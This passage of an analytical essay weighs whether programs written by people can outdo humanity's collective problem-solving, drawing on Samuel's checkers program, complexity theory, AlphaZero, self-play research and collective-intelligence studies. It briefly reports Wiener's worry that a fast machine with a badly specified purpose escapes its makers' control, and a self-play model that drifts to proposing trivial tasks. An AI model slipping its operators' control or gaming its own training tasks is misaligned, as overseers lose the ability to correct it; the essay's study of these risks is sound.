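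In Sukin's terms, this program is weakly self-modifying. Samuel wrote the instructions, about 650 of them for this kind of learning, and the program changed only the weights and the choice of terms. Yet it came to beat him. He knew roughly which features of a position might matter and how to find out which ones did, but he didn't know the answer, so the program could acquire a skill he lacked by running that procedure.

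Samuel's instructions did limit the program in other ways. He fixed the term for having more pieces than the opponent, because it defined the task. If its sign were reversed, he noted, the program would only get better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The program also couldn't invent terms, so it had to do without some concepts that expert players seemed to use and that Samuel had tried and failed to define. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

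Samuel's program did limit how well it could play, but that limit was above Samuel's own level. How far above is hard to say. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* reports that the program later won a game against the Connecticut state champion, who was ranked fourth in the country at the time. One game proves little, and Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, concedes that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. His program clearly shows that a program can exceed its author, but it did not exceed the best human players, even at checkers.

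### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought the checkers program showed something more alarming. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. He wrote that people took this to mean a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and so dismissed the dangers. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

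Wiener accepted that the program could consider only the factors its programmer had given it. But its tactics were often unforeseen, and he thought even its weighting of the factors showed originality. He also accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. If a machine works much faster than its operators, it can finish a task before they see what is wrong, so they need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

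This is a good argument, but the checkers program supports only part of it. Wiener wrote that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could no longer predict or beat his program, but that didn't prevent him from stopping it or restoring an earlier set of weights by hand. Wiener was worried about a fast machine with a badly specified purpose, and such a machine need not be better than its designer at anything except speed.

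Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In an excerpt on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer specified.

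His reply counts whatever follows from a program's rules as put in, and on that reading he was right, though the claim seems odd coming from a man whose own program had beaten him. He can't have put in the correct weights directly, because a year earlier he had written that they were "unknown and unspecified" when the program started. But he had put in the rules that led to them. He would have been equally right if the program had gone on to beat every player in the world, because those wins would also have followed from his rules. Read this broadly, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is the trivially true version of Sukin's premise, the one about what a program can compute.

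I doubt that Samuel meant it as a limit on skill at all.

Samuel's reply was mostly about will and intention. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and he complained in a draft that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for man's failings. In the same draft, he confidently expected computers to "invade" many of the domains that Wiener had once thought closed to them. He saw no conflict between these views, and there is none, because a machine with no purposes of its own can still be very good at solving problems.

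Wiener's view is more useful to Sukin than Samuel's. He thought that for a long time there would be some level of reasoning at which the brain was better than any machine, though that level might keep rising. But this was a forecast about the machines people would manage to build, and he did not base it on the fact that people write the programs.

### The best case for Lovelace

A modern defender of Lovelace can drop the word "only" and focus on "originate". An essay in The American Scholar does this, arguing that computers don't think but preserve our thoughts "in executable form". On this view, Samuel's program was Samuel's thinking about checkers, which the machine carried out faster and for longer than he could.

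Delacroix (2017), in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, offers a more careful defence. She argues that Turing replaced Lovelace's point about originality with a much easier one about surprise, and that he considered only trivial surprises. When he guessed a voltage wrongly, the surprise came entirely from his own mistake. A more interesting surprise comes partly from whoever causes it, because they were trying to originate something. In her view, machines did not yet try to do this. She proposes reversing Turing's question to ask whether we can surprise computers, which would require them to interpret what we do far better than they did when she wrote.

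Delacroix is right about the surprise argument. A broken thermostat can surprise its owner, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster who expected to lose. Surprise depends on the observer's expectations, so it is little evidence of the machine's ability. Her criticism is weaker against Turing's argument from learning, which doesn't depend on anyone being surprised.

It also does little to support Sukin's claim, because Sukin defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems. A machine that finds a proof has solved the problem, whether or not it was trying to originate anything. Crediting the proof entirely to the people who wrote the program would again make Sukin's claim true only by definition.

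To help Sukin, a defender would have to show that some important problems can be solved only by originating something, such as a new concept, and that no human-written program can do this. Samuel's program supports this a little, since it couldn't add a term to his list and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. But that was a limitation of one design in 1959, and later programs such as AlphaZero learned to judge positions without any such list. Delacroix thinks that machines might eventually originate something if they became good enough at interpretation, and her argument doesn't require them to rewrite their own programs first.

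### Missing access and missing ability

Sukin's example of a limit is a program that people have given no camera or internet connection. However it changes its data, it can't see the room or read a web page. The program lacks access, meaning the information that reaches it and the means it has of acting. This is different from ability, which is what it can work out from the information it gets. Similarly, a physicist in a windowless room can't tell whether it is raining, but can still do physics just as well.

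Turing designed his conversational test to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. The judge and the players communicate only by typing, because he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also argued that his proposed child-machine could learn even if it had no legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

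The example also doesn't separate weak from strong self-modification. An AI that can rewrite its whole program still has no camera unless someone attaches one, and people can give a camera and an internet connection to an AI that can't change its program at all. The scaffolds of present-day agents routinely include web search.

A harder case lies in between. Suppose somebody copies photographs into the memory of a program with no code for handling images. The program now has access to the pictures but may lack the ability to interpret them. A spam filter that can only add up word scores will never gain that ability. An interpreter could gain it by taking in an image-reading routine as data, but somebody or something would first have to find the right routine.

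Sukin's conclusion depends on the AI lacking ability, not just access to information. Access does matter, because reasoning from old records can't reveal tomorrow's weather readings or the result of an experiment that nobody has run. An AI cut off from new information would probably solve fewer problems than humanity, which has laboratories, telescopes and billions of observers. But the same would be true of an isolated human genius, or of an isolated AI that could rewrite itself completely. To show that the human-written program limits the AI, Sukin would have to compare it with people who have the same instruments and records, and explain why it would still solve fewer problems.

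## Whether a program can come to hold more than its designers put in

Information theory may supply the support Sukin's third premise needs. By a standard measure, a program that receives nothing from outside can never contain much more information than it started with, however long it runs. If a machine must contain more information to solve harder problems, then the program's ability would stay close to the level at which its writers left it. Samuel's "nothing comes out which has not been put in" expresses a similar idea loosely. The terms in the information-theory argument have exact definitions, so the step that fails is easier to find.

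### How much a closed program can contain

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, with no limit on time or memory. The first million digits of pi look random, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand records can be shortened by even ten bits. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language into another.

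Now suppose a deterministic program *p* starts with input *x* and runs for *t* steps, and call whatever it then has in its memory and output *y*. Anyone who wanted to recreate *y* could write a program that contains the shortest descriptions of *p*, *x* and *t*, together with a routine that runs *p* on *x* for *t* steps and prints the result. The routine is the same in every case, so its length is a constant, *c*. The shortest program for *y* can't be longer than this one. Writing K for complexity, we get:

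K(*y*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*x*) + K(*t*) + *c*

The number of steps, *t*, adds very little complexity. A trillion takes 40 binary digits, plus about a dozen bits to mark where the number ends. To gain a million bits from *t* alone, a program would have to run for about 2^1,000,000 steps, which no physical computer could do. A program with no input therefore stays within a few dozen bits of its original complexity, apart from the constant, whatever learning goes on inside it.

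The bound also covers programs that rewrite themselves, because the routine can replay the rewriting. If the bound kept weakly self-modifying AIs below humanity's level, it would keep strongly self-modifying ones below it too, and Sukin's distinction between them would no longer matter.

### Complexity and ability

*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, gives arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One argument against it uses the bound: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". Algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity.

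Peter de Blanc pointed out that this isn't quite true, in a message that McCabe (2008) quotes in full in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. De Blanc imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own. The copy does the same, and so on forever. No two machines in the line are identical, and only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first or simpler, so the line must eventually reach a machine more complex than the first. The machine that built the earliest such machine was simpler than its product.

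But the gain is tiny. A description of the billionth machine needs only the first machine and the number one billion, which takes 30 binary digits to write. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reports a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the *n*th version of any self-improving program likewise grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such programs could gain very little knowledge.

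But that treats complexity as a measure of knowledge, and de Blanc's machines suggest it isn't one. The billionth machine is more complex than the first but no better at anything. McCabe makes a similar point with a billion PCs, which together probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's but can do vastly more work.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave the fullest reply to this kind of argument. He accepts that a closed system can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity, but denies that this stops it from becoming more intelligent. He imagines a program that simulates evolution, puts 10⁴⁴ artificial organisms through a competition, and prints the winner. The winner may be far more intricate than the organisms at the start, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's, because running the program produces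 it. A few million random changes would make the system much more complex, but nobody would expect them to improve it.

His most extreme example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. That civilisation, with all its science, has a complexity of 400 bits. The human who wrote the program is far more complex, since specifying one particular brain takes more than 400 bits, but would presumably be much worse at solving problems. The example needs unlimited computing power, so it shows only that low complexity and great ability are compatible, and gives no reason to expect both in a program that people have enough computing power to run.

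Mahoney's list also includes an argument that doesn't involve complexity: an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents a version of this as a proof. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes "will later become able to solve", and in that sense a newborn who will later learn calculus can already do it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry.

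Complexity does limit one sort of ability, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem). No program can do this for all programs, and one that does it for every program up to a certain size must itself have a complexity of about that size or more. But making an AI more complex doesn't necessarily let it solve more problems. Yudkowsky points out that adding random bits to a program makes it more complex without helping it to solve anything.

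### Legg's theorem about prediction

Shane Legg proves a similar limit for learning in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next symbol. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least *n* bits, give or take a constant.

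The proof takes any given predictor and constructs a sequence that defeats it, by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of what it predicts. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always repeat the last symbol it saw. It guesses 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and the predictor is wrong every time.

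No predictor can learn the sequence made by taking the opposite of each of its predictions. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, this sequence must therefore have a complexity above *n*. The program for the sequence is the predictor with its output flipped, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least about *n* bits.

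Suppose people write a learning program of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. There is some sequence, with a complexity of about 800,000 bits or less, that the program will never learn to predict, even with unlimited time, memory and examples from that sequence. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* bits can learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, but his design runs every program up to *n* bits long in parallel, which means more than 10³⁰ programs for *n* = 100.

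The theorem supports Sukin's argument less than it seems to, because an AI could outdo humanity without being able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. Even a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn some extremely complex sequences, since it will learn any sequence that starts with a random string, however long, and then continues with 0s forever. The theorem also doesn't imply that the more complex of two predictors is the better one, because most of its complexity may be useless.

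The complexity that the theorem requires doesn't have to come from the programmers, either. The Kolmogorov bound includes the input, so a 100-kilobyte program that trains on a terabyte of data could become a predictor with a complexity approaching a terabyte, if its weights could store that much. The extra information has to change how the predictor responds to its input, and it has to come from somewhere other than the sequence being predicted. The predictor that repeats the last symbol would never improve on 1, 0, 1, 0, however long the sequence ran, because its response to each symbol is already fixed.

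People also seem to end up with more information than they started with. Mahoney estimated that the human brain can learn a billion bits, although it develops from only 10 million bits of genetic information.

A defender of Sukin could reply that people wrote much of the training data, so an AI trained on it would contain only what humanity already had. That reply doesn't apply to data such as telescope images and weather records, which may contain facts that nobody has noticed. It also assumes that two systems with the same information can solve the same problems. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is a good test of that assumption because it learned without any human games.

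### AlphaZero

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017 and published a full account in *Science* in December 2018. The program learns chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules of the game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To train it, the program repeats a cycle:

1. It plays against itself. Before each move, it looks ahead through hundreds of positions, using the network to choose which lines to explore and to judge where they lead.
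2. It records how often the search tried each move and who won the game.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. It plays more games with the adjusted network, whose better judgements make the next searches better as well.

Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way, but from a list of features that he supplied.

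People wrote only a small part of AlphaZero. DeepMind published the method as a few hundred lines of pseudocode, which together with the rules of chess comes to perhaps tens of kilobytes, not counting standard software libraries. The main layers of the chess network have about 22 million weights, all initially random, which take up roughly 90 megabytes at four bytes each. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any human. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

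By the Kolmogorov measure, almost nothing had happened. Anyone with the code, the starting seed of its random number generator and the number of training steps could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights. The 90 megabytes therefore have about the same complexity as the code. (In practice, small differences in timing between thousands of chips add some randomness, but the skill at chess didn't come from that.)

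AlphaZero was subject to the bound and still became better at chess than its programmers or anyone else, so the bound doesn't limit what a program can learn to do. This refutes the general argument from complexity, but it doesn't show how far AlphaZero's success extends beyond games with exact rules.

### Information that a limited observer can learn

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to illustrate what older measures of information miss. One of these measures, Kolmogorov complexity, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains nothing from the trained weights, because it could run the training itself instantly. Real observers can't, so they need thousands of hours of computation to get from the code to the finished player.

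A proposed measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, depends on how much computing the observer can do. For given data and a given time limit, it considers every program that can assign probabilities to possible data and generate samples within the limit. Each program gives a two-part description of the data, made up of the program itself and the information needed to record the actual data given the program's predictions. The second part is short if the predictions are good. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total description. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, and the average length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that time limit.

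Here is an invented example with three programs for the same data:

| Program | Its length in bits | Bits to record the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as random | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 second |
| Uses a large set of patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1 minute |
| Recomputes the data from simple rules | 300 | 0 | 300 | 1 century |

An observer with one hour does best with the patterns, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits. With no time limit, the simple rules do better, and the epiplexity drops to 300 bits. Similarly, a short chess program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game, but it would never finish, so a player with limited time needs a large store of patterns instead.

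In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues tested how much language models could learn from data generated by very short programs. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of these three values, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The researchers generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained models to predict the final row from the first. The data for each rule came to 100 million tokens, and the results were very different:

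- **Rule 15** produces a simple repeating pattern. The models quickly learned to predict it almost perfectly, and both the epiplexity and the entropy were low.
- **Rule 30** produces rows that look random. The models made no progress, so the entropy was as high as it could be and there was almost no epiplexity.
- **Rule 54** produces complicated patterns that are partly predictable. The models kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

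The generating programs were nearly identical and did the same amount of work, but only one produced data with a lot for the models to learn.

Another experiment with rule 54 suggests why. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the rows in between first. With enough computing power, the models that could write out the intermediate rows suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. The models that had to predict the final row directly couldn't do that much computation, and seem to have learned about larger patterns instead, such as shapes that move along the row and collide.

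High epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a given task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the final position either before or after the list of moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were considerably better than the others at judging how far one side was ahead, but about equally good at solving chess puzzles. Most of the information in natural data is random detail rather than learnable structure. In a large collection of small images, random detail such as exact pixel values made up over 99% of the information.

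The proofs are also much weaker than the experiments. If certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers assume, then there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is a very slow rate. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much larger the best model of some data can be than the program that generated them.

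### Why learning systems run out of steam

A fixed program may be able to represent a brilliant solution but never find it. Even if complexity sets no useful limit, the program's way of learning may stop working while its problem-solving power is still far below humanity's.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of disappointment with learning programs. One after another had improved for a while and then stopped, so AI researchers had come to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known of these programs were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by modifying the ones it had. Eurisko could also rewrite part of itself, its rules for searching, but it still got stuck.

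Hall also gives a theoretical argument for the fallacy. Every learning system needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations over others before it has seen the evidence. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn. Samuel's short list of features sped up his checkers program's learning and limited what it could learn. If every practical learner needs a strong bias, none can be completely general.

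Hall doesn't think this settles the matter. Evolution also searches among small changes to what it already has, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled organisms. AI has also improved since he wrote. He observed that programs either learned from experience within one predefined area or were general but had to be "taught" by programming. AlphaZero still fits that description, but large language models learn from examples and work in many fields.

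Researchers have tried to combine the two by training language models on problems the models invent. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, review systems in which a model proposes tasks, tries to solve them, and sometimes judges its own answers. Many improve at first but soon level off or get worse. In one system, the model began to propose trivial programming tasks, such as writing a function that returns its input unchanged. Some systems work better when researchers periodically add correct answers from outside.

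Liu and colleagues argue that self-play works only as long as it keeps producing more learnable information, which they measure by epiplexity. Tasks that are too easy have nothing left to teach, while tasks that are too hard look like noise. In their view, lasting improvement requires three things:

- Proposing and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, so that a model can train itself to do things it can't yet do. As it gets better at solving, it must also get better at proposing and checking.
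- The model's capacity must grow, through more weights or longer reasoning, so that it can absorb what the new tasks contain.
- The system must look for new information outside itself, and choose it to suit what the model is ready to learn.

The experiments used three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits given inputs and outputs. Writing programs gave much more learnable information than the other two tasks. But over many rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the model got worse at solving tasks.

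The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues warn that the measure is new and can't replace tests of accuracy. The results are reasonable evidence that existing methods stall, but much weaker evidence that meeting the three conditions would be enough, because nobody has yet built a system that clearly meets them.

AlphaZero avoided these problems partly because chess makes self-play unusually easy. The rules determine who has won, and the program's opponent is always as strong as it is. Few problems outside games, mathematics and programming have solutions that can be checked so reliably. Still, none of the three conditions requires an AI to rewrite its own program. A program can search the web, spend more time reasoning or add weights to a network, as long as its designers provided for this.

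### Wiedermann's computability argument

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used a different kind of limit to argue that machines will not become superintelligent. Logicians sort problems that no ordinary program can fully solve into levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. The halting problem is on the lowest level, since it involves deciding whether there is some step at which a program stops. A harder problem is deciding whether there is some input on which a program runs forever. This problem is in the class Σ₂, because the answer is yes when there is an input such that the program is still running after *every* number of steps.

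Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, models thinking systems as machines that interact with their surroundings and change over time in ways that no single program determines. In theory, this makes them more powerful than Turing machines. The systems form an infinite hierarchy, and he argues that Σ₂ is an upper limit on human-level intelligence. Anything beyond the human level counts as superintelligence. The difficulty of some problems in Σ₂ grows faster than any computable function, so he concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would not solve them or lead to superintelligence.

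We can't infer much about what people can actually do from an upper limit on human intelligence. There is no good evidence that anyone can solve even the halting problem for all programs, so humanity may be nowhere near Σ₂. The argument also uses a different standard from Sukin's. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Wiedermann expects future machines to solve the problems that people can solve, but much faster and more reliably. A machine that solved in a week everything humanity would solve in a century would be superintelligent by Sukin's standard, but no higher than we are in Wiedermann's hierarchy.

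### Whether people escape these limits

The formal limits also apply to people, at least if a computer could in principle simulate people. Some sequence would then contradict humanity's predictions at every step. There is also no sign that people can solve the halting problem in general. Yudkowsky thinks a closed self-improving AI could not find the Busy Beaver number for 100 states, which is the longest that a 100-state Turing machine can run before it stops. But he also doubts that humanity's descendants would ever agree on the number, even with infinite time and space.

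Humanity can store far more information than today's models. If a brain can learn a billion bits, as Mahoney estimated, then 8 billion people can hold up to 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, half a million times what a trillion 16-bit weights can store. But much of that information is duplicated or of little use for solving hard problems, like people's memories of their own kitchens. The comparison also depends on the size of today's models, and designers could build a bigger model without letting it rewrite its own program.

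Individual people's learning also slows down. Hall notes that we learn rapidly as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, and that a scientist can become too attached to one way of thinking. He sees no such limit for the scientific community, because its members have different biases and some of those biases will eventually suit the problem. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that works like a scientific community. This would take far more computing power than one human-level machine, but none of the machines involved would have to change its program.

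The scientific community didn't have to change its own program, either. Human genes have changed very little since modern science began about four centuries ago. Nearly all the progress came from what people observed, wrote down, taught one another and built, which in Sukin's terms is closer to changing data than to changing a program. Scientists could also find their mistakes through experiments, a check that the self-play systems Liu and colleagues reviewed mostly lack.

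## How to measure the problem-solving power of all humanity

Science has advanced mainly through records, teaching and tools, so adding up the abilities of individual people is a poor way to measure what humanity can do. Sukin's phrase "cumulative intelligence" sounds like a sum but could refer to at least four standards. An AI can meet some of these standards and fail others, even on a single problem.

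Suppose a city wants to know, three days ahead, how high its river will rise in a flood. The errors in this table are invented:

| Standard | Who makes the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual | The world's best hydrologist, working alone from the published river levels | 40 cm |
| Pooled answer | Ten thousand people, whose guesses the city averages | 60 cm |
| Organised work | A flood agency whose specialists have spent thirty years improving a computer model | 12 cm |
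| Full priority | The same agency after governments pay for thousands of new gauges and hundreds more scientists | 5 cm |

An AI with a typical error of 20 cm beats the best hydrologist and the crowd but loses to the agency. With readings from the new gauges, its error might fall to 4 cm, and it would then pass all four tests. If the agency has the new gauges and the AI has only the old data, the AI's loss could reflect worse data rather than less ability.

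Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes closest to using the best individual as the standard. Sukin's total is at least organised work, meaning what people solve in a given time with their institutions, records and tools. It may be higher, because "ability" normally includes what people could do but haven't tried to. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine had taken about four years to develop. That year, the first Covid-19 vaccines went from a published genome to authorisation in under a year, partly because governments and companies made them a priority. We therefore learn little about humanity's total when an AI outdoes people on a problem they have mostly neglected.

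Humanity can't give every problem priority at once. Many of the scientists who worked on Covid-19, for example, put other research aside. A fair total includes only what humanity could solve by dividing one supply of people, money and time among all its problems, and what the AI could solve by dividing one supply of computing power in the same way.

### Votes, averages and shared errors

A pooled answer can be far better than a typical contributor's answer. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for this, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. With three judges, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

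If each of 101 judges has a 60% chance of being right, about 61 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correct majority needs only 51, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Shared errors can remove most of the gain. Suppose three questions in four are straightforward, and each judge gets those right 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, perhaps because all the judges read the same mistaken newspaper story, and each judge gets only 30% of those right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority of 101 judges gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 75% of the time, and adding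 more judges wouldn't improve that.

Averages of numerical guesses have the same weakness. If people's guesses vary around the truth with variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* guesses has an expected squared error of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If people's errors are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of their pooled guess shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, but with a correlation of just 0.1, it never falls below a tenth of σ², the expected squared error of one person's guess. By this measure, the pooled guess of all 8 billion people would be only about as good as that of ten people whose errors are uncorrelated.

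Many problems, such as finding a proof, don't suit votes or averages. But if people can recognise a correct solution when they see one, only one of them has to find it. If a million people each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%, even though a vote among them would almost certainly fail. This is a much better argument for the power of large numbers of people, but it also requires them to try different things.

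### Research on groups and diversity

In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page used a simulation to test whether teams benefit from members with different approaches. They arranged 2,000 positions in a circle and gave each a random score. Each simulated problem solver had a list of three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher score. In a team, one solver continued from where another had got stuck. Teams of ten solvers picked at random did slightly better on average than teams of the ten best, because the best tended to have similar step sizes and get stuck in the same places.

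Hong and Page also proved a theorem that others often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was nearly trivial once one accepted its assumptions, and that it did not support claims about diversity among real people. The simulation is also limited because its scores are random. Knowing the score at one position reveals nothing about its neighbours, so there is little for an expert to learn. In 2019 the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues tried smoother landscapes, where a good method was more likely to work elsewhere, and found that teams of the best individuals often beat diverse teams.

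Experiments with real groups are also disputed. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in performance. The average intelligence of a group's members predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

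In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the evidence and found little support for a general factor. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three experiments and concluded that members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. A 2021 analysis of 1,356 groups again supported a general factor and found that the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check.

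Whoever is right, the experiments used small groups that worked together briefly, so they provide little evidence about a research field in which thousands of people build on one another's results for decades.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game online against the World, a team that anyone could join. The team had a day to vote on each move. Four strong young players recommended moves, and people argued about them on a message board. More than 50,000 people took part. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

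Yudkowsky uses the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He infers that beating a thousand brains working in parallel does not take a thousand times the processing power of one brain. He suggests that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them.

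The game supports that modest conclusion, but it is poor evidence about humanity as a whole. The World wasn't a team of the best available players, and a beginner's vote counted as much as a master's. Its members also planned in public, where Kasparov could read what they wrote. More importantly, Kasparov is human, so the game tested only part of humanity, without its best chess player. By the best-individual standard, humanity's ability at chess that year was Kasparov's. Nobody tested what humanity could do if it gave the game full priority, which might have meant a hundred grandmasters working together for a year.

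The game also shows how much organisation helps. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, won in 32 moves against a crowd that voted without any real discussion. Kasparov said he put more effort into his game against the World than into any other, although few of the voters would have lasted long against him alone.

### Intelligence in a civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher to whom Yudkowsky was replying, thinks that organisation and accumulated culture account for most of what people can do. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* describes human intelligence as "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and little knowledge to build on. Chollet thinks that people with exceptionally high IQs today are also limited by their surroundings, so they don't solve exceptionally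 more problems than others. He concludes that a superhuman AI would take billions of people a long time to build, and that it could no more build an AI greater than itself than a single person could.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2021 that recursive improvement happens at the level of a civilisation rather than inside one mind. When someone invents a better way of doing arithmetic, everybody can use it, including the people who will invent the next tool. He also pointed out that large projects, such as the Manhattan Project, choose their specialists from enormous populations. A single AI with average human ability would add the equivalent of one person to a population of billions.

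If Chollet and Chiang are right, the organised-work standard is the one that matters, and it is very high, which supports Sukin's position. But on the same view, an AI has a way to catch up, because it can use the intelligence stored in books, scientific papers and software, which are easy to copy. It would still lack whatever people haven't recorded, such as a technician's feel for a difficult instrument, and things that can't be copied, such as laboratories.

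Yudkowsky replies that Chollet seems to need a general rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, is a counterexample to that rule. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero, is a clearer one. No human could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the leading masters, but the program did so in three days. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be an exception when chess and Go are not, and notes that human civilisation, like AlphaGo Zero, taught itself.

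Yudkowsky also argues that brains are a bottleneck. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had only ordinary computers for their experiments, the field might advance 50 times faster. He has no data for this figure, but it is hard to believe the speed-up would make no difference.

Refuting the general rule doesn't show that any AI exceeds humanity's total problem-solving power. In chess and Go, a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. If progress on most of humanity's important problems depends on slow experiments, that dependence could be the exception Yudkowsky asks for.

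### Kelly's objections

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *WIRED*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that progress also requires experiments. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, he says, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

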